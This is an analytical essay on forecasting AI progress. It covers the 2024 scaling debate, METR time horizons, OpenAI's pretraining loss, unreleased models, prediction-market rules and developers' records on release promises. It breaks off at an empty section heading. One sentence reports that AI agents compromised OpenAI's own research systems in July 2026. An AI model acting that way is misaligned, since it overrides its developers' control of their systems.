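Until 2024, developers had improved their models largely by scaling, or training bigger models on more data with more computing power. Many people expected GPT-5 to repeat the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Then, according to Understanding AI, The Information reported that Orion improved on OpenAI's earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. A Bloomberg story, quoted in Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns*, added that Orion did poorly on coding questions it had not been trained on. Bloomberg also reported, citing three people, that Google's next Gemini was below expectations, and it counted the delay to Claude 3.5 Opus as part of the same pattern.

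Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* collected these reports and quoted Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, as saying that the 2010s had been "the age of scaling" and that everyone was now looking for the next thing. One theory was that companies were running out of good text to train on. A year earlier, Sutskever had called the data situation "still quite good".

Marcus made the pessimistic case most strongly in *CONFIRMED*. He wrote that "scaling is running out", that language models would become a commodity, and that the financial bubble around them might burst quickly, though he did not expect the models to disappear. His new evidence was thin, consisting of a podcast remark by the investor Marc Andreessen and a post in which The Information's editor summarised the Orion story.

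Marcus made a better argument a few months later in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, where he compared the missing GPT-5 to the dog that did not bark in the Sherlock Holmes story. OpenAI had billions of dollars, eager customers and rivals close behind, so it had strong reasons to build GPT-5, but it had still not launched it. This is a reasonable way to argue from an absence. A missing release is stronger evidence that a developer has no good model when we are more confident that it would have released one.

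On the other side, Patel and colleagues dismissed the reports as "fear, uncertainty and doubt" and argued that companies were using their largest models to train smaller ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, whom Willison (2024) quoted just after OpenAI previewed o3, accepted the talk of a wall only "in a very narrow sense", since larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had. But developers could now also spend computing power while a model was answering, and Clark thought that, with this included, progress had if anything become faster. Amodei was less certain. He said in the interview that Willison quotes through Bloomberg that scaling laws are "empirical regularities" and not laws of the universe, and that he would bet on them continuing.

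Clark and Marcus therefore agreed about much of the evidence but disagreed about what counts as scaling. Marcus had defined it as adding data and computing power without fundamentally changing a model's architecture. Reasoning models such as o3 keep the same basic architecture and use more computing power, so they arguably fit his definition. Marcus could reply that the improvement came from a new training method, which is the kind of change he had been asking for.

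### What happened to Orion and to the field

The reporters were largely right about Orion. When OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5, many users were unimpressed, and the company soon announced it would withdraw the model from its developer interface because of the cost. In *New Large Generative AI Models Face Continuous Delays*, Pastor counts GPT-4.5 among the biggest disappointments in OpenAI's history.

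Pastor then repeats the pessimistic argument with new missing models, citing the mid-May 2025 report on Behemoth's delay, noting that GPT-5 is late, and complaining that there is no news of Claude 4. GPT-5 and Claude 4 were both released within three months.

Finding out whether the field had stalled requires a measure that covers many models over several years. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, provides one called the 50% time horizon. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on a collection of tasks, most of them in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long human experts take on tasks that the model completes half the time.

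*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) calculated how fast this figure had been doubling. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements for METR in November 2026.

| Period | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | About 210 days |
| 2024 | About 185 days |
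| January to August 2025 | About 135 days |
| METR's estimate of November 2026 | About 3.6 months, or 110 days |

The best public models had a METR time horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026, on a new, harder set of tasks. METR has changed its tasks over the years, so small differences between these figures mean little, but the upward trend is clear.

Even forecasters who expected fast progress underestimated it. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that METR's time horizon for the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, was at about five hours. By early March, METR estimated about 12 hours for its successor, which was released two and a half months after it. The confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to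 test such a model properly.

Greenblatt's 2025 conclusion shows that a field can advance even when its largest models disappoint. By then, companies had finished several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, and none had produced a very large jump in capability. Progress was still about 50% faster than the historical rate.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes most of the acceleration to reasoning models. Epoch fitted trends to four measures of capability and found that progress had sped up on three. On those three, reasoning models started from a higher level than other models and improved two to three times as fast. The exception was a test in which models have only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools.

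The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, dates the break in one of these measures, Epoch's general capabilities index, to mid-to-late 2024. If so, the pace doubled at about the time people were debating whether progress had hit a wall. According to nostalgebraist, the speed-up at first came only from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, so OpenAI was pulling ahead even though it had the best-known disappointing model.

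These measures are weighted towards programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's figures with what OpenAI and Google measured in their own daily work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This gap is a good reason not to read "27 hours" as three days of work in any job. But OpenAI's internal figure was also rising, though more slowly, so Naam's comparison does not support the claim that the field stalled.

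### OpenAI's pretraining record

In 2024, outsiders on both sides were guessing about how OpenAI's training runs had gone. OpenAI later published some of the answers in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the pretraining loss of its base models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code kept out of the training data.

Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token in the sample, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, then takes the negative natural logarithm and averages the results:

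loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

A lower loss means better predictions. According to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Put another way, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year at first and then by about 17% a year. (These are growth rates, not percentage points.)

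The slow years partly support the pessimists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though they were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Anyone who said in November 2024 that OpenAI was gaining little from pretraining was describing its products quite accurately.

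The exception was GPT-4.5, formerly Orion, which scored about as well at predicting text as GPT-5.5, a model from 2026. Orion was well ahead of its time by this measure, yet customers found it disappointing and OpenAI found it too expensive to keep selling. Whether it "fell short" therefore depends on whether it is judged by how well it predicted text or by whether it was worth the price.

The slow years also seem to have been partly specific to OpenAI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site, reports METR's observation that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That would explain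 a sudden improvement without any new law of progress. It is one forum commenter's reconstruction, though it fits the dates.

Pretraining loss is an incomplete measure of capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll's report on the same essay, large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic greatly improved the models but hardly changed their loss. Loss fell faster in 2026, but METR found no matching jump in general capability indexes. Its researchers suggest that some models use longer answers better than others, which can raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss.

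The curve itself may be unreliable, because the sample is small and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement, although Mowshowitz doubts this. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

### A worked example

Bayes' theorem gives a way to calculate how much a missing release should change someone's mind. The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody outside the companies knows the real ones. Suppose that 30% of large training runs produce a disappointing model, that developers leave 80% of the disappointing models unreleased, and that they also leave 30% of the good ones unreleased, for reasons such as cost or safety. Out of 100 training runs:

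| | Released | Unreleased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disappointing | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Good | 49 | 21 | 70 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Of the 45 unreleased models, 24 are disappointing. Learning that a model is unreleased therefore raises the chance that it is disappointing from 30% to about 53%, which is a meaningful increase but still close to even odds.

The result depends heavily on how often developers hold back good models:

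| Share of good models left unreleased | Chance that an unreleased model disappointed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 77% |
| 30% | 53% |
| 60% | 36% |
| 80% | 30%, so the absence says nothing |

Marcus is in effect claiming that the top row applies when he argues from the dog that did not bark. That claim was more plausible for OpenAI in early 2025 than it would be today, because a developer may now have a strong model and offer it only to vetted partners.

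An insider's report can matter as much as the missing release. Suppose anonymous sources are three times as likely to call a model disappointing if it is disappointing as if it is not. Such a report would then raise the probability that the model is disappointing from 53% to about 77%. Reporters had this kind of evidence about Orion.

The last step of the pessimistic argument is much weaker. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the field has stalled, and that 60% of large runs disappoint in a stalled field, compared with 30% in normal times. Developers would leave 60% of all their models unreleased in a stalled field and 45% in normal times. One missing model would then raise the chance of a stall to only about 13%. Missing models at three companies would raise it to 21% if the cases were independent, but they probably weren't in 2024, because all three could have had the same reason to move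 chips from bigger models to reasoning. Someone can therefore be fairly confident that Orion disappointed but still learn little about the field from its absence.

### Whether an unreleased model must be stronger

The worked example gives little support to the opposite conclusion, which some people draw, that companies are hiding their best work. In it, 21 of the 45 unreleased models are classed as good, but this means only that they met their developers' expectations. A good model may still be worse than one already on sale. Behemoth was finished but unreleased, and its own developer apparently did not want to use it.

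Timothy B. Lee argues that a company with a dramatically better model could sell it at a high price, which also counts against the idea that an unreleased model is secretly strong. But Mythos Preview was dramatically better at finding software flaws, and Anthropic kept it from most customers for safety reasons. Lee's argument works better for a model that is only expensive than for one that its developer considers dangerous.

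The best evidence that a developer has a stronger model than those it has released is a result it publishes from that model. OpenAI has repeatedly published results from models that customers could not use, such as its gold-medal Olympiad result in 2025. In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, and Techkoll reported the result the next day. OpenAI's chart of pretraining loss also includes an unnamed internal model ahead of GPT-6.2, its best public model.

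Such results show that a company can do something, but not how easily or how often. In September 2026, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of nonstop work by one agent, so part of OpenAI's advantage over its customers was computing power rather than the model. Companies also choose which results to publish, and outsiders rarely hear about problems on which an internal model made no progress.

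Half of the researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected developers to keep more of their best models to themselves in future. On a broader reading of the interviews, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves. Field and colleagues used Claude to sort the transcripts into categories, so the exact counts deserve some caution. Interviewees also thought that leaks and a culture of boasting could reveal what unreleased models can do.

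If the interviewees prove right, more good models will go unreleased, and a missing release will become weaker evidence of failure.

Even invited outsiders can tell the public only part of what they learn about a company's AI capabilities. METR had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusion, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

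### How long capabilities exist before the public gets them

A public release shows only that a capability existed by that date. If a model released in June can do something, its developer had that capability by June and perhaps long before. The lack of a public model in May doesn't show whether the developer had the capability by May. A preview or result published before the release establishes an earlier date, as OpenAI's Olympiad result did for advanced mathematics.

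There is no systematic record of the lag, but a few dated cases give an idea of its size:

| Capability | Already existed by | Available to the public | Minimum lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, when Altman showed it to Bill Gates | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| A model called o3 | December 2024 | April 2025 | About 4 months |
| The o3 preview's best ARC-AGI-1 score | December 2024 | December 2025, with GPT-5.2 Pro | About 12 months |
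| Mythos-level capability | 24 February 2026, when staff began using an early version | 9 June 2026, with Fable 5 | About 3.5 months |

The date for GPT-4 comes from Marcus. Field and colleagues note that OpenAI has said it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work before releasing that model. The two rows for o3 differ so much because OpenAI first released a weaker model under that name. Each lag is a minimum, since the model existed in some form before anyone outside the developer heard of it. The sample also leaves out capabilities that no developer has yet disclosed or released, which could have the longest lags.

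One much shorter estimate comes from *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), which found two unnamed models on METR's chart of Anthropic's models that shared dates with public ones. The gaps in score were 1.6 to 1.7 points, or roughly three weeks of progress at Anthropic's rate of about 29 points a year. But dprkay was guessing that the unnamed and public models were different versions of the same base models. Even if that is right, the comparison shows how far apart two versions scored, not how long Anthropic had possessed either of them.

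The lag matters more when progress is fast. Kinniment and colleagues tested only public models, so their 27-hour time horizon is a minimum for the models that existed in November 2026. If time horizons double every 3.6 months inside companies too, a lead of three weeks would mean an internal horizon of about 31 hours, a lead of three and a half months about 53 hours, and a lead of seven months about 104 hours. The seven-month figure dates from a period when OpenAI released major models much less often, so a lead closer to the middle figure seems more likely for an ordinary model. That estimate could be badly wrong for a model that a company has decided not to sell.

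## How to use a roadmap in a forecast

A roadmap is a developer's public statement of what it intends to build or release and roughly when. The developer may have a capability months before the public does, and may then sell it under an unexpected name. A roadmap therefore raises several separate questions, which people often confuse.

### Three questions in one announcement

When a developer announces a model, a forecaster can ask:

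1. When will the capability exist, whether or not anyone outside the developer can use it?
2. When will a model with the announced name ship?
3. When will the public be able to use the capability, from any developer and under any name?

If the capability is the o3 preview's high score on ARC-AGI-1, it existed by December 2024 but wasn't publicly available until December 2025. A model named o3 was released in April 2025, so a forecaster who answered "April 2025" to all three questions would have been right only about the name.

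The public cannot use a capability before it exists, so the probability that it exists by a given date is at least as high as the probability that the public has it by then. The probability that a model is released under the announced name by that date can be higher or lower than either.

Musk's remarks about Grok 5 mix all three. IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) reports that he wrote in September 2026 that Grok 4.9 might match GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable and that Grok 5 might surpass everything. Asked how close Grok 4.8 was to artificial general intelligence, he replied that Grok 5 would be the model to reach it. If the capability in question is beating Claude Opus 5.5, the bar he used in November, customers can probably already buy it in Claude Fable 5.2. People will have to agree on a test for general intelligence before they can forecast it. Only the question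 about the name depends mainly on xAI's schedule.

### How the rules of a question change the answer

Questions on forecasting platforms come with resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether a forecast came true. On Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 6 cents implies a probability of roughly 6%. Manifold works similarly with play money, and Metaculus combines its users' forecasts without trading. Model releases are a popular subject. The Information reported that bets on a single OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million.

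In July 2025, a handful of traders on Manifold's *When will Meta release Llama 5?* gave Meta a 40% chance of releasing Llama 5 before January 2026 and a 63% chance before July 2026. In August, the question's creator ruled in an update that the name had to include "Llama 5", so a model called "NewShinyModel" would not count. Meta released Muse Spark instead in April 2026, and the answer was No for both dates. If the question had been about Meta's next flagship model, the answer for July would have been Yes.

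Question writers handle renamed models differently. In Manifold's *In which quarter will Claude 4 be released?*, the creator promised to accept a "Claude 4 in spirit" if Anthropic stopped numbering its models. In Manifold's *Will Claude 3.5 Opus have a higher Chat Arena Elo than GPT-5?*, the creator ruled out successors such as Claude Opus 4, so traders were betting on a model that, by July 2025, was unlikely ever to compete.

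The answers a question offers also affect what its forecast means. Manifold's *When will Llama 4 Behemoth weights become publicly available?* (2025) offered four periods, and traders put 62% on the last one, after 1 September 2026. There was no option for "never", so the 62% covered both a very late release and no release at all.

Access is harder to define than a name. Polymarket counts an open beta or an open waiting list as a release of Grok 5, according to *Grok 5 released by December 31?*, a page on ClearMarket, which tracks prediction markets. It also accepts a model with another name if people recognise it as the same kind of step from Grok 4 that Grok 3 was from Grok 2. Kalshi excludes closed betas but allows a release limited to an expensive subscription, according to ClearMarket's *Will xAI release Grok 5 by December 31, 2025?* (2026). If xAI offered Grok 5 through an open waiting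 list, Polymarket would count that as a release, but Kalshi might not.

Claude Fable 5 shows why a question's wording matters. Anthropic launched it on 9 June 2026, and Struct's *Grok 4 released by December 31* lists the Polymarket question on "Claude 5" by 30 June at 100%. But a question about whether the public could use Claude 5 on 20 June would have resolved No, because Anthropic had suspended access by then. Struct also lists "a Claude Mythos model" by 9 June at 100%, although only approved organisations got Claude Mythos 5 that day.

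Forecasters should read all of a prediction market's rules, because whoever writes them often copies from an older question. Polymarket's rules for Grok 4 require an announcement by Anthropic, although xAI makes Grok. Kalshi's rules for Claude 5, reproduced in Solflare's *When will Anthropic release Claude 5?*, name OpenAI as the source for verifying the outcome.

### How the odds on release dates turned out

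Grok 5 has missed enough deadlines to test traders' forecasts several times. The Polymarket odds below come from PolymarketScan's *Grok 5 released by...?*, Orrery's *Grok 5 released by June 30, 2026?* and ClearMarket. The Kalshi odds also come from ClearMarket, and the Manifold odds come from Manifold's *xAI (props)*.

| Date of the odds | Platform | Grok 5 released by | Odds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
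| Before the end of 2025 | Polymarket | 31 December 2025 | 0.2% | No |
| Before the end of 2025 | Polymarket | 31 March 2026 | 6% | No |
| March 2026 | Manifold | 1 August 2026 | 64% | No |
| 25 April 2026 | Polymarket | 30 June 2026 | 9% | No |
| 3 June 2026 | Polymarket | 30 June 2026 | 6% | No |
| 3 June 2026 | Kalshi | 30 June 2026 | 14% | No |
| 3 June 2026 | Kalshi | 30 September 2026 | 83% | No |
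| 3 June 2026 | Kalshi | 31 December 2026 | 87% | Open in early December |

Traders gave low odds to every deadline within about three months, and they were right each time. Polymarket gave only 6% for March, even though Musk's own target at the time was the first quarter of 2026. For two deadlines four months or more away, traders gave 64% and 83% and were wrong. This is probably because traders can see that there is no beta or launch event as a deadline approaches, but further ahead they have little except the developer's word.

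The Kalshi odds also rested on very little money. Traders had spent a total of about $10,000 on all the Grok 5 deadlines, and ClearMarket thought that Kalshi's price for June was higher than Polymarket's because so few people were trading. Polymarket's *Next Grok Model (4.7+) released by...?* is an extreme case. In early September it showed a 53% chance of a release by 18 September after $10 of trading, which could be one person's bet and is weak evidence about xAI.

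Forecasters erred in both directions about other developers. Metaculus' *Will Claude 3.5 Opus be released before October 1, 2024?* had a community forecast of 69%, but the answer was No. A second Metaculus question, *When will Claude 3.5 Opus be released?* (2024), ended with 81.5% on a date after 1 January 2025. That was correct, but the question did not close until that day, so the final figure was hardly a forecast.

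Forecasters were too pessimistic about some later models. On 9 May 2026, traders on Manifold's *Claude 5 (Anthropic) release date* gave a 23% chance of a release before July, and Anthropic launched Fable 5 a month later. Kalshi's odds had reached 71% the day before the launch. The Metaculus page for *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (lbiii, 2024) also shows a forecast for GPT-6 from about October 2025, with a median of March 2027. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra about six months before that median date.

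When a platform offers several deadlines, a forecaster can subtract each deadline's odds from the next one's to see when traders expect the release. In Polymarket's *Grok 4.20 released by...?* (2025), the odds of release at the start of February 2026 were 15% by 14 February, 66% by 28 February and 92% by 31 March, so traders put 51% on the second half of February and 26% on March. These figures are more useful than a single date because they also show how much traders disagreed.

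### Why lists of broken promises give no rate

A forecaster with no prediction market to consult usually gets a starting probability from a reference class, a set of similar past cases with known outcomes. Journalists' lists of broken promises cannot supply a rate because they leave out the promises that were kept.

Fast Company Middle East's *AI vaporware* lists seven products that did not appear in 2024, among them Claude 3.5 Opus, a new version of Amazon's Alexa and two home robots. Seven failures would be a failure rate of 70% if AI companies had promised 10 products for that year, but only 7% if they had promised 100. Readers can't work out the rate from the article because it leaves out everything that arrived on time, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had promised in the same sentence as Opus. The list also includes GPT-5, although the article acknowledges that OpenAI had never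 officially promised it for 2024.

Forbes' *The OpenAI Graveyard* (2026) has the same problem, though it covers a single company. It collects OpenAI products and deals that are dead, delayed or still undecided, including the video app Sora and a licensing deal with Disney that was to bring a $1 billion investment. The collection shows that OpenAI drops some projects, but not how often it does so. The undecided entries might still succeed, and a device designed by Jony Ive belongs to a different class from a language model.

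Some lists do count successes. State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded all 69 of the forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%. The forum post *2025 in AI predictions* marks predictions by various people as correct or false. Both mostly grade people's predictions about the field. Their grading method is worth copying, but the 48% hit rate doesn't apply to product announcements, because a developer predicting its own launch knows far more and controls the outcome.

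### A small reference class

The table below covers well-documented statements by four developers since June 2024. A statement qualifies if it names a language model and gives a time frame that has ended. Repeated promises about one model count separately.

| Statement | Developer | Model and promised time | What happened | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku, by the end of 2024 | Released on 4 November | Yes |
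| June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Opus, by the end of 2024 | Never released | No |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku, by the end of the month | Released four days late | No |
| February 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-4.5, within weeks | Released that month | Yes |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini, in a couple of weeks | Released after 12 days | Yes |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5, in a few months | Released after four months | Yes |
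| April 2025 | Meta | "Little Llama", in the next few months | Never released | No |
| April 2025 | xAI | Grok 3.5 beta, the following week | Never released | No |
| August 2025 | xAI | Grok 5, by the end of 2025 | Not released | No |
| Late 2025 | xAI | Grok 5, by the end of March 2026 | Not released | No |
| July 2026 | xAI | Grok 4.5, the next day | Released on time | Yes |

Developers kept five of these 11 promises, or 45%. Of the nine launches they covered, five eventually happened under the announced name. Both figures are probably too low for AI models in general, because people write about famous failures and forget launches that went to plan. The 45% counts Haiku as a broken promise for missing its date by four days, which could be excused. It also counts Grok 4.5 as a kept promise, which could be excluded because Musk gave the date only a day ahead, when Axios was already reporting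 the launch.

Developers kept three of the five promises about the next few weeks, compared with two of the six that reached further ahead. As a rough check, nearly half of the older software products that Bayus and colleagues studied were more than three months late, and that sample seems to contain only products that eventually launched.

So 45% is a reasonable starting estimate for a dated promise by an AI developer, if the forecaster is ready to revise it substantially.

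### Two calculations on waiting

A forecaster also needs to know how the odds change with time. Suppose that in each month an announced model has a 15% chance of release and a 5% chance of cancellation, and otherwise stays pending. Of the models that leave this waiting state, 15 out of every 20 do so by shipping, so 75% eventually ship. The share that has shipped after *n* months is

0.75 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)

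because 80% of the models still pending at the start of a month are still pending at its end.

| Months since the announcement | Shipped | Cancelled | Still pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 5% | 80% |
| 3 | 37% | 12% | 51% |
| 6 | 55% | 18% | 26% |
| 12 | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Eventually | 75% | 25% | 0% |

Someone who is 75% sure that a model will ship should therefore bet against its release within three months. People easily miss this because "it will ship" and "it will ship within three months" feel like nearly the same belief.

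In this first calculation, a pending model is as likely to ship next month as it was at the start, however long people have waited. That is unrealistic if some announced models were never going to appear. Suppose instead that half of all announcements are dead from the start, while each of the others has a 30% chance of release every month. The chance of a release in the first month is again 15%, but now every month of silence counts against the model. After six months, a live model would still be unreleased with probability 0.7⁶, or about 12%, while a dead one certainly would be. The chance that the model is still coming is therefore

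(0.5 × 0.12) / (0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5) ≈ 11%.

The answer depends on how far people trusted the announcement in the first place:

| Months of silence | Chance it is still coming, starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 41% | 74% |
| 3 | 26% | 58% |
| 6 | 11% | 32% |
| 12 | 1% | 5% |

All these rates are illustrative. The second calculation suits Behemoth, which Meta stopped mentioning in 2025. It suits Grok 5 less well, because Musk keeps talking about it and so keeps giving people reasons to think that xAI is still working on it. (A developer can of course keep talking about a dead project, but it is harder than saying nothing.)

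When forecasters stop expecting one model to be released, they may also expect another sooner. A trader on Manifold's Claude 4 question reasoned that if Anthropic cancelled 3.5 Opus, Claude 4 would be next and might come sooner than people expected.

### OpenAI's research intern

Developers also set capability targets that are not tied to a product. On a livestream in October 2025, Altman called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (quoted in Engadget, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had reached the first goal.

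OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks while people direct it, some of which would occupy a skilled researcher for a few days. It published several measurements from inside its research organisation:

- By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI agents a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000 worth.
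- Agents worked for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June their total running time had been lower than the humans'.
- Researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though they also had much more computing power.
- From January to July, agents generally became more successful at tasks of several lengths. More than half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention.

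Most of these figures measure activity and are weak evidence of results. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the 3.1 figure as days of "research output", but OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, and an agent can run for a long time without producing anything of value. OpenAI cautioned that the overall pace of research would probably not keep up with these numbers. The figure on interventions is closer to the target, but it covers tasks of at most a day, while the definition mentions tasks of a few days.

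Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) raises the main objection, which is that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and published its own assessment. Nobody outside the company can check the work. It is also hard to imagine OpenAI announcing in September that it had narrowly failed, so its announcement of success is weaker evidence than an outsider's would be.

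OpenAI does not seem to have invented an easy definition at the last minute, though. In March, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) had already described the planned intern as handling tasks that would take a person a few days. But it called the intern "autonomous", whereas the September definition has a human directing it, so OpenAI may have relaxed that part. METR's 27-hour time horizon, which is more than three working days, is outside evidence that makes the claim believable for software tasks.

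OpenAI probably reached the target as it defined it. It is less clear whether the company has something that a research group would recognise as an intern, mostly because people disagree about how much supervision an intern may need.

### Capability targets and product dates

A product date is easy to check because anyone can see whether the model is on sale, but developers can easily miss it because they may have to delay even a good model. In July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, after agents had compromised its own research systems. Such a pause can delay a launch, but it affects an internal target much less, because OpenAI could meet that target with whatever models its researchers already had.

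Capability targets are easier to keep for this reason, and harder for outsiders to check. Forecasters also seem to do fairly well with capabilities when someone else measures them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was mostly accurate on five benchmarks related to AI research. But vague capability targets slip just as product dates do. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and in January 2026 he predicted the same for the end of 2026.

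The best remedy is to write the resolution criteria before the deadline. For OpenAI's March 2028 target, a forecaster could ask whether a named outside evaluator will find that an OpenAI system can, without human intervention, choose a research question, run the experiments and produce a result that independent experts judge worth publishing. OpenAI may mean something easier, and it would be useful to learn that in 2027.

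### Weighing a developer's record

In the table of announcements, OpenAI kept three promises out of three, Anthropic one of three, xAI one of four and Meta none of one. Nobody should conclude that OpenAI always keeps its word and Meta never does. With so few cases, a sensible estimate lies between the developer's own record and the overall rate. One way to get it is to add a few imaginary cases at the overall rate of 45%. With four of them, the estimate is

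(promises kept + 4 × 0.45) / (promises made + 4),

which gives about 69% for OpenAI, 40% for Anthropic, 36% for Meta and 35% for xAI. The number four is a matter of judgement, and a larger one pulls every developer closer to 45%.

A track record is also mainly a guide to promises of the same kind. The list in Forbes suggests that OpenAI's good record with language models is a poor guide to its plans for phones, browsers or deals with film studios. Musk was right about Grok 4.5 a day ahead but wrong about Grok 5 when he predicted it months ahead, so his longer forecasts deserve less trust than xAI's average implies. The Information reports that his companies have long missed aggressive deadlines, including some for AI models in 2025.

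About 16 months have passed since the first dated promise of Grok 5. When an event hasn't happened in 16 monthly trials, a standard estimate of its chance in the next month is 1 in 18, or about 6% (the method adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure). By that estimate, xAI has roughly a one in six chance of releasing Grok 5 by the end of February 2027, within the period Musk suggested in November. News about the model could justify a higher estimate, but most of it currently suggests a lower one, since Grok 4.8 is still partly in beta and Musk has also spoken of a Grok 4.9.

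## When an announcement binds a developer

In November 2026, Musk only made a prediction about Grok 5. If xAI has not released the model by the end of February 2027, he will have been wrong again, but he may not have broken a promise. Anthropic told its customers in June 2024 what it would do, yet people who complain about missing models often treat the two statements alike.

### Predictions, intentions, promises and policies

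Statements about future models fall into roughly four kinds:

| Kind | What the developer tells people | Who relies on it | What would count as breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | What will probably happen | Forecasters and investors | Nothing, though the speaker is at fault for not believing it |
| Statement of intention | What it currently plans | Customers making their own plans | Never having had the plan, or arguably dropping it and letting people go on believing in it |
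| Promise | What it will do, so that others can count on it | Customers and partners who act on it | Not doing it, unless a stated condition fails or those people let the developer off |
| Standing policy | What it will do whenever a certain situation arises | The public, governments, staff and rivals | Acting against it while it is in force |

Companies write "we will" for all four kinds of statement, so the wording alone rarely shows which kind a statement is. It is more useful to ask whether the developer controls the outcome and whether it invited people to rely on it.

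Anthropic's launch post for Claude 3.5 Sonnet passes both tests. Anthropic wrote that "we'll be releasing" the Haiku and Opus models later that year. Because Anthropic decides what it releases, was addressing customers, and gave a deadline without conditions, the sentence was a promise, though a fairly light one. By November, Amodei was describing only an intention, a plan without a date, but this change in wording did not cancel the earlier promise.

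Altman's post of February 2025 was mostly a statement of intention. He called it an update to OpenAI's roadmap, and readers could expect a roadmap to change, as this one did when OpenAI released o3 after all. His statement that free users would get unlimited chat access to GPT-5 was closer to a promise. When GPT-5 came out in August, free users got ten messages every five hours, after which OpenAI switched them to a smaller version. Whether this broke the promise depends on whether the smaller version counts as GPT-5.

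Musk's November remark that Grok 5 might soon beat Claude Opus 5.5 is a prediction, because he doesn't control how good the model will be. Any release date he gives also reflects some intention, since he decides when xAI releases the model, so people feel let down when he misses it.

### Whether dropping a model is a fault

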